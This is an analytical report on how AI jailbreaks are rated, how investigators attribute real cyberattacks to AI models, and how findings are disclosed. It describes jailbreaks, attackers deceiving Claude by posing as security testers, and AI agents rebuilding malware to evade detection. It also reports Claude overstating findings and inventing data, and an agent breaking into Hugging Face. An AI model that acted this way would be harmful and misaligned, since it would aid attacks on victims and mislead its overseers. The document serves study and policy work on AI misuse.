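The reviewer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores and uses a table of bands to convert the total into a provisional level.

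That level is a floor. Reviewers may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it, and allows for others:

- a single output is dangerous enough to demand a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software
- the developer has no quick fix, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental about the model
- the jailbreak combines with other known ones to create a greater risk

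The floor prevents a developer from arguing for a lower rating after completing the scoring, but the developer can still give low scores on the axes.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's published worked examples. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. It gives a rating of CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old technique for slipping commands into a website's database, because common tutorials already teach it.

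### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

In Anthropic's other examples, a jailbreak gets an imaginary model to find Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in all three, but Anthropic rates the jailbreak as more serious in the two set in December 2021, when the flaw was new. In the third, set in the present, every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

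Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* gives Log4Shell a base score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without an account, without much difficulty and without tricking anyone into clicking on something, and the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable program. None of this has changed since 2021, so the base score hasn't either. A CJS rating, however, is incomplete without a date, because it describes what a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time, whereas CVSS describes the flaw itself.

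On this scale, the whole June dispute over Amazon's finding is about the first axis, capability gain. If Anthropic was right that eight other models could write the same exploit and many could find the same flaws, the gain was zero or close to it. A gain of zero would have made the finding CJS-0, however easy the technique was to use. If the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, as Fox Business reported, the gain would have been near the top of the axis. The scale could not have settled which account was true, but it would have shown both sides that they needed a fair comparison with other models. Neither side published one that outsiders could check.

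### The CNAS axes and 0DIN's formula

CNAS proposed its own four axes for rating jailbreaks while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on, and depth is the length of task it survives. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to material that enables severe harm otherwise out of reach. "Diffusion" measures how many people can use the technique. At the lowest level, only one sophisticated team can use it. At the next, less skilled groups share methods. Above that, the technique is published, and at the highest level there is a published prompt that anyone can paste.

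CNAS's reviewers would use the four judgements to choose a response, ranging from patching the jailbreak, to restricting the model to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. If the jailbreak unlocks cyberattack skills for many more people, the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. CNAS does not add the judgements into a total score. None of these responses requires one, but two officials could choose different responses based on the same four judgements.

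0DIN, the company that counted jailbreaks of Fable 5, scores a technique from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains the method, which uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

- **BV** (vendor blast radius) is the share of tested AI companies whose models the technique works on, with a cap of five companies.
- **BM** (model blast radius) is the share of tested models it works on, with a cap of 31.
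- **RT** (retargetability) is the share of tested subjects it works on.
- **FD** (fidelity) is the average quality of the outputs on a scale of 0 to 100, divided by 100.

0DIN's code documentation gives sample values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.667 and 0.8 for these variables, in that order, which produce a score of 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or about 6.95.

The formula is easy to apply, and two people with the same test results will get the same score. But it has no variable for what an attacker could get elsewhere, and its subjects don't include cyberattacks. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion Giving Back to the AI Safety Community* lists seven subjects: methamphetamine, fentanyl, nerve agents, anthrax, gene editing, the text of Harry Potter, and copyrighted material in general. Each counts equally towards retargetability. A technique that works only on anthrax, or only on Harry Potter, and on one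 model from one company gets about 4 out of 10 if the output is perfect.

| | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks | Not scored |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability |
| Works over long tasks | No separate axis | Depth | Not scored |
| Effort to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Not scored |
| Who can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not scored |
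| Number of models affected | No separate axis | No separate axis | Both blast radii |
| Result | Sum, which sets a floor | Judgement, matched to a response | Weighted sum from 0 to 10 |

A simple trick that gets the same hacking advice out of every company's model can raise 0DIN's score and lower the CJS score. A cyber version of 0DIN's formula would give the trick a higher score because it affects every model. In CJS, Anthropic's scale, advice that an attacker can easily get from any model is likely to count as an existing tool, which lowers the capability gain. Both results are valid because the scores measure different things. 0DIN measures how powerful a technique is against the industry, which is useful to a company buying or testing AI products. CJS measures how much worse off the world is because of a weakness in one model's safeguards.

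### The Forum's proposal and the example of CVSS

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. Ferreira describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These match three of the four axes in Anthropic's July draft, so the Forum seems to have kept the core of it. Anthropic published its draft with help from partners, while the Forum represents several competing developers. Their backing gives the new scale a better chance of becoming a common language, although it would grade their own models.

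Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* presents the history of CVSS as a warning. For years, US federal agencies had to fix software flaws by deadlines that depended mainly on CVSS scores. The scores describe how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether attackers are using it or whether the affected machine is connected to the internet. The article cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method that takes circumstances into account.

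A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be valuable but difficult to build. EPSS draws on security companies' records of attacks across the internet, but most evidence of jailbreaks in use is in AI developers' private logs.

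The article also argues that a jailbreak score should depend on where the model is running, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers. This argument holds when somebody hijacks another organisation's AI system, but it matters less for the misuse that CJS addresses, where the attacker is the model's own user and can supply whatever tools the attack needs.

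### Whether adding up the axes makes sense

A trusted tester might keep secret a jailbreak that worked once and revealed a devastating new flaw in one program. That jailbreak would get the top score of 4 for capability gain but nothing for breadth or discoverability, so only ease of weaponization could raise its total. A public prompt that gives novices a little help with many kinds of attack can collect points on all four axes, so it could easily rank higher.

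Anthropic addresses this by reserving the right to raise the level, and its first example of a reason to do so is almost exactly this case. This works, but it means that a reviewer's judgement would replace the score in the cases that matter most.

A better defence of adding the points is that risk is usually a product, as in the invented table of attackers and losses, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic "in spirit". If every extra point on any axis multiplied the danger by, say, three, then four extra points would always multiply it by 81, whichever axes they came from. This would also explain the rule about zero gain. Multiplying by zero gives zero, but zero has no logarithm, so a scale that adds points needs a separate instruction to stop when the gain is zero.

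The defence depends on a point being worth about the same on every axis. Going from a secret technique to a public one might multiply the number of attackers by thousands, while going from two types of attack to four might barely matter. Anthropic could test this by asking experts which of two jailbreaks is more severe, for many pairs, and comparing their answers with the totals.

### Whether raters would agree

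Chu and colleagues split each question into parts because, they argue, existing methods that judge an answer as a whole are inconsistent and often disagree with human judgement. Scoring four axes separately may help human reviewers in a similar way. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of Scale AI, a company that tests models, similarly recommends scoring the request and the answer in a single exchange separately, so that an alarming request with a useless answer doesn't look severe.

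Parts of the rubric can still be ambiguous. In June, Amazon's technique was a secret between trusted parties, which points to a discoverability score of 0. But it was also little more than asking the model to repair code instead of reviewing it, which many users might have tried by accident, and that points to the maximum score. Two careful reviewers could therefore follow the same rubric and give opposite scores. A measured cost of finding the jailbreak, like those in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, would reduce this ambiguity.

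The obvious test is to have several people rate the same jailbreaks independently, but the raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each rate 50 jailbreaks, and each puts 40 of them at CJS-0 and 10 above it. They agree on whether a jailbreak is above zero in 40 of the 50 cases, or 80%. But two people who each picked ten at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

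(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Each reviewer considered ten jailbreaks worth worrying about, but they have only five in common. Anthropic expects most jailbreaks to be minor, so a high rate of agreement would be easy to achieve and would show little. The July draft reports no test of this kind and, as an early draft, could hardly have included one. A government should still want to see one before it bases an order on a CJS rating.

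### Who picks the baseline

Capability gain determines whether there is any score, and it depends entirely on the tools used for comparison. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, programs that test software with random inputs, public collections of exploits, and "comparable publicly deployed resources". It does not specify which AI models count, how much effort the reviewer must put into using them, or whether they may be jailbroken too.

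Including downloadable models in the baseline can change the measured uplift. On 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse, Oathout and colleagues found that the leading downloadable model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A reviewer who leaves downloadable models out of the baseline will overestimate the gain from many jailbreaks. A reviewer who assumes that the downloadable model can replace a jailbroken Fable 5 on every task will underestimate the gain, because the downloadable model gave no prohibited answer to more than half of the prompts, and prohibited answers are not always good ones.

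Developers also influence the baseline by releasing models. Anthropic used eight models to show that Amazon's exploit was unremarkable, and five of them were its own. Those five were a sensible choice because attackers could use them. But this means a company that releases a capable model with weak safeguards lowers the severity of every later jailbreak that gives the same help, including jailbreaks of its own next model.

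Under CNAS's plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on models from across the industry, so the developer would not choose the baseline. This would answer Gleave's complaint that companies contest the severity of findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. The testing would be slow unless the agencies kept a standard set of models and tools ready, and they would have to update that set constantly.

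### When every model can help

The baseline for Log4Shell rose because defenders wrote scanners, found the flaw and patched most of the important systems, so a model that finds it today is less dangerous. A baseline can also rise because attackers' tools have improved. If five public models learn to write exploits that only one could write last year, a jailbreak of any one of them adds less and its rating falls, even though the total danger has increased.

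Suppose the same 100 criminals could use a jailbreak in any one of five models to break into companies. Fixing one jailbreak would stop none of them, because they would switch to another model, so each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero. Each developer could truthfully report that its own jailbreak made no difference, even though fixing all five would stop all 100 criminals.

Defenders of the scale can reply that it is a tool for deciding what to do about one jailbreak of one model. A severity score that stayed high for every model would not help a security team decide which jailbreak to fix first. Taking the jailbroken model offline would hurt its legitimate users without stopping criminals. Security professionals made much the same argument about Fable 5 in June. If the danger comes from the whole market, the remedy has to cover all of it, through minimum standards for safeguards or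 better protection for likely targets.

The reply is right about urgency, but a developer that relied on it alone would never have a reason to act before other developers. Reviewers could avoid most of this problem by recording two figures: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, and how dangerous the output would be if nobody else offered it. A developer could use the first figure to decide how quickly to act on its own. If the first were low and the second high for many models at once, regulators would know that the industry had a shared problem, which they couldn't see from a list of CJS-0 ratings.

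## Showing that AI was used in a real attack

Severity scales such as CJS estimate what an attacker could gain from a model. After a real attack, investigators have to work out what the attacker did gain, usually from incomplete records. A statement that "AI was used" in an attack can mean any of three findings:

- The attacker used a model at some point.
- The model performed a particular step, such as writing the malware or sorting the stolen files.
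- The attack would have failed, or cost more, without the model.

If a criminal has a chatbot translate a phishing email, the first two findings are true but the third is not, because a free translation website would have worked just as well.

### What each investigator can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has the account details, the prompts and the answers. If the model worked as an agent, the transcript also contains the commands it ran and their results. The developer can't see what the attacker did with other tools or other companies' models, and may not be able to tell whether a success reported in the transcript was real.

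The victim, or a security firm working for it, has the malware, the network traffic and the login records. These can show that an attack happened and how much damage it did, but they rarely contain prompts. One exception is malware that contacts an AI service while it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental examples.

| Finding | Developer alone | Victim or security firm alone | Both together |
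|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker used a model | Can show that an account made requests that look like an attack | Can rarely show it | Can tie the account to a known attack |
| The model performed a step | Can show what the model wrote or ran | Can show that the step happened | Can show that the model's output reached the victim |
| The attack depended on the model | Can show how much work the model did | Can show how well defended the target was | Still need a comparison with other tools |

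Investigators link the two kinds of record through details that appear in both, such as a server address or a file's digital fingerprint. If a transcript shows a model writing a program at 2 p.m. and an identical file arrives on the victim's server ten minutes later, the model almost certainly wrote it.

Even then, the account holder may not be the attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a political hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. The accounts were in the names of the keys' owners, who were also victims and whose own requests were mixed in with the hacker's.

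Sometimes the developer has no records to match. An attacker can download a model and run it privately, or the developer may have deleted the logs before anyone discovered the attack. Intruders can stay in a network for months, while Anthropic keeps most Fable 5 traffic for only 30 days.

Neither kind of record can show what would have happened without the model. Controlled trials can estimate this for people in general. For a particular attack, investigators can ask what the same group managed before it had the model, or have experts repeat the step with ordinary tools.

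### Code style, speed and boasts

Investigators without transcripts often rely on how the code looks. In a July 2026 report on Russian espionage, Microsoft (2026) noted that one malicious program had a consistent style and descriptive comments, and concluded only that its author "might have" used AI to write it. That caution was justified. Suppose 60% of AI-written malware looks like this, and 20% of human-written malware does too. An investigator who started with even odds would then put the chance of AI authorship at 75%. Investigators also can't tell from the style whether a model wrote the whole program or only tidied it up. Nor can they tell whether the attacker needed a model, since people wrote malware of this kind long before language models could.

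Speed is weak evidence for a similar reason. Ordinary scanning tools can send thousands of requests a minute, so a very fast attack gives the victim evidence of automation but not of AI. A developer that sees thousands of rapid requests to its own model can rule out a person typing each one, but a script may have been sending tasks that a person planned. To show that the model saved time, investigators would also need to know how fast similar attackers worked without it.

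Attackers' own claims are even weaker evidence. Someone selling a hacking tool has a reason to exaggerate what its AI does, and may be mistaken about which AI it uses. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" while secretly passing its customers' requests to a different model. Even if an attacker did use AI, it may have been for something trivial.

### The November 2025 espionage report

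The best-known claim that a model carried out most of a real attack comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations, and it linked the group to the Chinese state. The group falsely told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

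Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated this, opening by saying that, according to Anthropic, the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

#### The model's share of the work

Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, which included looking for flaws, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not say what it had counted.

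The share of the work credited to the AI depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples, but they made most of the important decisions.

The percentage also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that building it was the hardest part of the system. He also said that Claude had to wait for a person to review its findings before testing a target's defences. "80 to 90%" may therefore fairly describe the routine work, but it is a poor measure of how autonomous the campaign was.

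According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Login details it claimed to have obtained did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. Investigators who rely on transcripts could likewise count an intrusion that the model made up. Anthropic says that it validated the successful intrusions but does not explain how.

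#### The complaint about missing indicators

Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise with a report like this, which are traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools already detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Some researchers called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

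Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented its account, because it said it had notified the authorities and affected organisations, and they could have contradicted it. It is more reasonable to worry that Anthropic exaggerated, because a report that Claude can do the work of a team of hackers also advertises Claude.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those organisations could look for the attackers and check parts of the account, but everyone else still had to trust Anthropic. Publishing the indicators might have confirmed that the attacks happened, but it would have proved less than some critics implied, because a server address doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the commands. Outsiders would also have needed extracts from the transcripts to determine that.

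Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools. Anthropic acknowledges that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If he is right, Claude saved the group a lot of labour, but a state that can employ ten hackers could have run the campaign without it.

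The attackers' identity is a separate question with its own evidence. Klein said that the targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities and that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups. The attackers also mostly worked office hours and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that a state group would choose an American model whose developer was likely to notice. The choice is puzzling, but her suggestion that the group wanted to be seen is speculative.

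### A Russian campaign seen from both sides

The evidence is stronger for a 2026 campaign that a security team and an AI developer each investigated. Microsoft reported on July 31 that a group had tampered with Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues in several countries to steal guests' accounts and infect their devices. It identified the group as part of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had the malware, the network traces and the software the attackers used to manage infected machines. It said AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations, but the only specific clue it described was comments in the code.

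In its September report on the campaign, Anthropic says it observed Russian-speaking operators using Claude to build lists of targets, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Anthropic counted more than 20 targeted organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine or to military drones, and at least three compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It identified the hotel attacks as the ones Microsoft had described.

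This time Anthropic published indicators, which readers can compare with Microsoft's report. Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft found malware disguised as a "Cloud Sync Service". Together, the reports make it very likely that the attackers used Claude in a real campaign, and fairly likely that Claude performed several of the steps. Outsiders still can't verify individual steps, because Anthropic did not publish the transcripts.

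The two reports are not fully independent, either. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement about AI may be based partly on what the developers told it. Its evidence of malware and victims doesn't depend on what they said.

It is much less clear whether the campaign depended on AI. Microsoft says part of it resembled phishing that Midnight Blizzard had been doing since August 2024 and did not appear fundamentally new. The group could therefore probably have carried out similar attacks without Claude. The most plausible gain was speed, particularly in replacing malware that defenders had learned to detect, but neither company published figures from before and after the group adopted AI.

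Another case in Anthropic's report is better evidence that AI made a difference. The political hacker with the stolen keys appears to have worked alone, but targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Anthropic says campaigns like this would previously have required a team. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say what this person could do before using Claude, and skilled individuals broke into many organisations before language models existed.

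Anthropic adds that none of the operations relied on an entirely new technique, although it says this hacker exploited a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software. Claude helped develop that exploit, which worked on at least four sites.

All of the report's cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. This is mildly reassuring about the jailbreaks reported in June, but Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about two months of that time. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects.

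### The "Trim" tool

*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks. On March 31, a user called Trim posted advice on a Russian-language forum about getting past Claude's safeguards. By June 21, Trim was advertising a product that would scan a website for weaknesses and produce a report in under ten minutes.

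The evidence comes mostly from Trim's own posts. Trim, the seller, claimed that one bypass worked in 90% of attempts, but no published test supports that figure. Another forum member confirmed the methods in a detailed reply, but anonymous support on a criminal forum is weak evidence. Mascellino does not describe any victims.

The product may not even have used Claude. Trim said the product ran on Claude Opus 4.8, through a key bought for $4 from a reseller on the messaging app Telegram. The key may have been stolen, or the reseller may have been supplying another model, as the group Anthropic caught had done. Anthropic could probably settle this if it knew which key Trim had used.

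Trim also advertised that the product's instructions to Opus came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. This claim, like the prompt Pliny published, is little evidence that anybody bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and copying Fable 5's instructions would not give Opus Fable 5's abilities.

The product also included a second AI model, GLM-5, and 14 conventional scanning tools. The conventional tools may have found most of the weaknesses, with the models choosing among the results and writing the report. A tester could check this by running the product on the same practice websites with and without the models. So far, the case shows that criminals want to sell tools based on Claude, but not that this one works or that anybody has used it to attack a victim.

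### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Commentators linked the theft to AI before Binance had explained how it happened. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026), from October 30, is one example.

Three days later, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) presented the use of AI as a fact in its headline, but its summary said that security experts "believe" North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. The FBI had blamed North Korea for the theft, but a belief about the hackers' general habits is not evidence that they used AI in the Binance theft.

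Binance published its first account on November 3. According to the summary in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The hackers compromised two engineers' computers, using a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, and eventually used a third engineer's computer to take the money. The AI tool in the company's account was Binance's own internal tool, which Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, lists among the things the hackers used.

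Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that on October 20 the attacker had used this tool to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal considered this the only new element. He said the other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused passwords, and "none of it required a model". Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. But his argument is consistent with the published facts.

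Segal's argument is about what the attack required, so it doesn't rule out that the hackers used AI in the other steps. They could have used a chatbot to write the fake recruiter's messages and left no trace of it at Binance. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI is "making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this as blaming AI for the breach, but the quoted words are about hacking in general. Zhao and Segal could both be right, because AI can make a task easier without being necessary for it.

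If Binance logged the requests to its internal tool, it could have evidence of both the attacker's prompts and the effects on its network, which investigators normally have to get from separate organisations. Binance could then establish exactly what the tool did. It would be harder to know whether the hackers could have reached those two computers without the tool.

### Attributing a trend to AI

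Even if investigators resolved every case above, they would not know whether AI has made cyberattacks more common or more damaging overall. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations, but said its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks was uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which they say "rarely allow for confident attribution" of a trend to AI.

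A rise in recorded attacks can have causes other than AI, including better detection. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 32% rise in attacks on people's accounts and identities in the first half of 2025. If defenders had gone from detecting 50% of these attacks to detecting 66%, the recorded number would have risen by 32% with no change in the real number. The source of the figure said only that the increase "may reflect" attackers' growing use of AI.

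Bengio and colleagues therefore judged AI's contribution separately for each type of activity:

| Activity | Recorded trend, 2024–2025 | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely |
| Stealing data and passwords | Increase | Limited, probably secondary to other causes |
| Developing attacks | Increase | Some, probably secondary to other causes |

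They could not tell whether AI had added anything substantial to attackers' existing skill in developing attacks, but they thought some data thieves would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. These judgements predate Mythos Preview and every model released since, so AI's contribution may well have grown. They also wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete attack by itself in the real world. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was testing suggests that it is no longer safe to assume this hasn't happened.

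More threat reports of the same kind would not show how often attackers use AI. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable rather than typical. To estimate the frequency, investigators would need to examine a random sample of attacks in the same way every year, whether or not anyone suspected AI. Even that would undercount attackers who used a model privately and left no sign of it.

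## Who checks the evidence and what can be disclosed

Anthropic published server addresses and malware names from the Russian hotel campaign, but not the transcripts. The transcripts would have been better evidence of what Claude did, but they would also have given other attackers a worked example. Nearly every claim about a dangerous capability has this problem, because somebody could misuse the material that would prove it.

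Publishing details after a fix is safer for software flaws than for jailbreaks, and the claim is easier to check. Once users have installed a patch, a maintainer can describe the flaw fairly safely, and anyone can still download the old version and repeat the test. When a developer changes the safeguards on a model it hosts, outsiders usually lose access to the old version and can't repeat the test, but the published technique may still work on another company's model.

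### Proof without publication

One partial solution is to let an outsider examine the evidence privately, as Anthropic did when it showed Amazon's report to Moussouris. She could describe what the researchers had asked for, but nothing in Luta Security's post suggests that she ran the tests herself, and readers had to trust an expert one side had chosen. The evidence is stronger when outsiders reproduce the result. Coopersmith explains that Anthropic passes suspected flaws to six outside security firms, which reproduce them before writing reports for maintainers. Anthropic engaged those firms, but the maintainers can judge the reports for themselves.

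Delayed release works best with a deadline. In April, Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each flaw they had described within 135 days of reporting it. Without such a limit, a maintainer could keep a flaw secret forever by never repairing it.

A redacted transcript can show that the model stopped refusing and how many turns that took, but usually not that the answer was correct, because the finder has to remove the dangerous details. An expert still needs to see the full version to check the answer.

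Testers can also publish a measurement and keep the method secret. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that AISI took about five hours to break models' safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. These figures don't help anyone attack a model, but they depend on the testers' skill and access, and readers have to take them on trust.

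The need to keep details of individual flaws secret doesn't justify withholding totals. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the 244-page system card for Mythos Preview gave no count of new flaws, list of CVEs, breakdown by severity or false-positive rate. Anthropic had a good reason not to name the flaws, because over 99% of them were still unpatched, but a false-positive rate wouldn't help an attacker. Anthropic later published most of these figures on its dashboard.

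### Hash commitments

A finder can also withhold a document and later prove they already had it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The finder publishes the string now and the file later. Anyone can then run the file through the same function and check that the strings match.

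When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues listed hashes of documents about unpatched flaws and exploits in web browsers, cryptography libraries, a phone's lock screen and other targets. They used the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function.

The method relies on two tasks being impractical. The first is working back from the hash to an unknown document, which would take about 2^224 guesses. The second is preparing two documents with the same hash, which would let the finder reveal whichever turned out to be more convenient. The second task is easier because any matching pair will do, but it still takes about 2^112 attempts, or roughly 160 million years on a machine that computes a billion billion hashes a second.

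Short documents are easier to guess from their hashes. Suppose a finder hashes a single sentence naming a file and a type of flaw. If the program has 10,000 files and there are 100 types of flaw, an attacker can hash all one million possible sentences within seconds and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this.

Even a perfect hash doesn't show that the document is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the guess that was correct.

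On November 2, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes of findings that the company had reported or planned to report. Each entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer. The severity ratings appear after the report goes out, and the project's name appears when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays in the ledger with a note, so readers can count the withdrawn findings.

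The dates are less reliable. They come from Anthropic's own records, and Coopersmith says they can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. This matters in disputes about who found a flaw first, such as the cases where VulnCheck thought a patch predated Anthropic's report. A hash proves that a finding existed by a certain date only if someone else had recorded the hash by then, for example in a web archive.

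The same method would work for a jailbreak transcript, with the same limits. It could show that a finder had the transcript in June, but not that the model had produced it.

### What each party gains from a rating

A developer usually benefits when a jailbreak of its model gets a low severity rating, since a high one can frighten customers or, as in June, lead a government to act. When its model finds flaws in other people's software, the developer benefits from high ratings, because a long list of critical vulnerabilities advertises the model. Anthropic therefore had reason to play down Amazon's finding and play up those of Mythos Preview, though this doesn't show that it was wrong about either.

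Finders gain attention, and sometimes money, from high ratings. Security firms sell protection against the threats they describe. Testers who depend on developers for access or contracts have a reason not to criticize them. A rating is more persuasive when it goes against the rater's interest, as when Amazon warned about a company it had invested in.

Governments can act on evidence that nobody else has seen. In June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from officials. Secrecy can be legitimate if publication would expose a technique or an intelligence source. But Commerce could have published the results of running the same tasks on other models without revealing how Amazon's researchers had worded their requests.

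Anthropic's draft CJS scale also creates an incentive against secrecy, because it gives a secret technique no points for discoverability. A finder who responsibly keeps a technique secret can therefore lower the rating of their own discovery.

### Secrecy agreements and self-grading

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave criticised how developers handle jailbreak reports. They wrote that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, that those with bounty programmes demand broad non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), and that developers grade the reports themselves, using unpublished criteria.

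Researchers found that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason for such silence, because a written record that a company knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence.

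The NDAs have no time limit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast them with the older custom in software security, where people who found a flaw kept it quiet for a few months while the vendor fixed it, and could meanwhile warn others who were affected. Under the AI companies' agreements, it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may report it to more than one of them.

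Developers have reasons for these rules. Publishing a jailbreak before the fix could help someone cause serious harm, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Anthropic said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it made its bounty invite-only so it could give testers timely feedback. Testers also receive the harmful questions the company uses to grade attacks, and publishing those would let developers or attackers tune their systems to the test. Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because they need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

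These reasons justify hiding prompts, questions and dangerous answers, but not permanent silence about whether someone broke a model or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose NDAs that let people who find flaws describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. They also want published grading criteria and appeals to an independent expert.

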